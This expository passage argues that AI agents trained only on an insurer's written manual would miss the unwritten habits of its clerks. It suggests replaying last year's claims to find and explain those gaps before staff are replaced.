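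Suppose an insurer's manual tells clerks to send any claim above $10,000 to a senior colleague. In practice, the clerks also ask that colleague about smaller roof claims from one town, because a builder there once inflated his bills, but nobody added this to the manual. A team of AI agents working from the manual would pay the builder's smaller claims without asking. On the ships Hutchins watched, too, the real division of labour looked little like the official one, so a developer who copied only the official one would have missed much of how the crew worked.

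Unwritten knowledge often leaves traces. If the claims files show that clerks kept questioning bills from that town, a model could notice the pattern and perhaps guess the reason, but the files may show nothing if the clerks settled everything by telephone. The agents could still learn from their own losses, which might be acceptable for roofs but not for hospital doses. Some habits aren't worth copying anyway, such as a second signature that a manager introduced because one clerk was careless.

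The insurer could find out what the agents had missed by having them decide last year's claims from the manual alone, and then again with access to the office's messages. Where their decisions still differed from the clerks', it could ask the clerks why. A company that replaced its staff before doing this might never learn the reasons for the differences.
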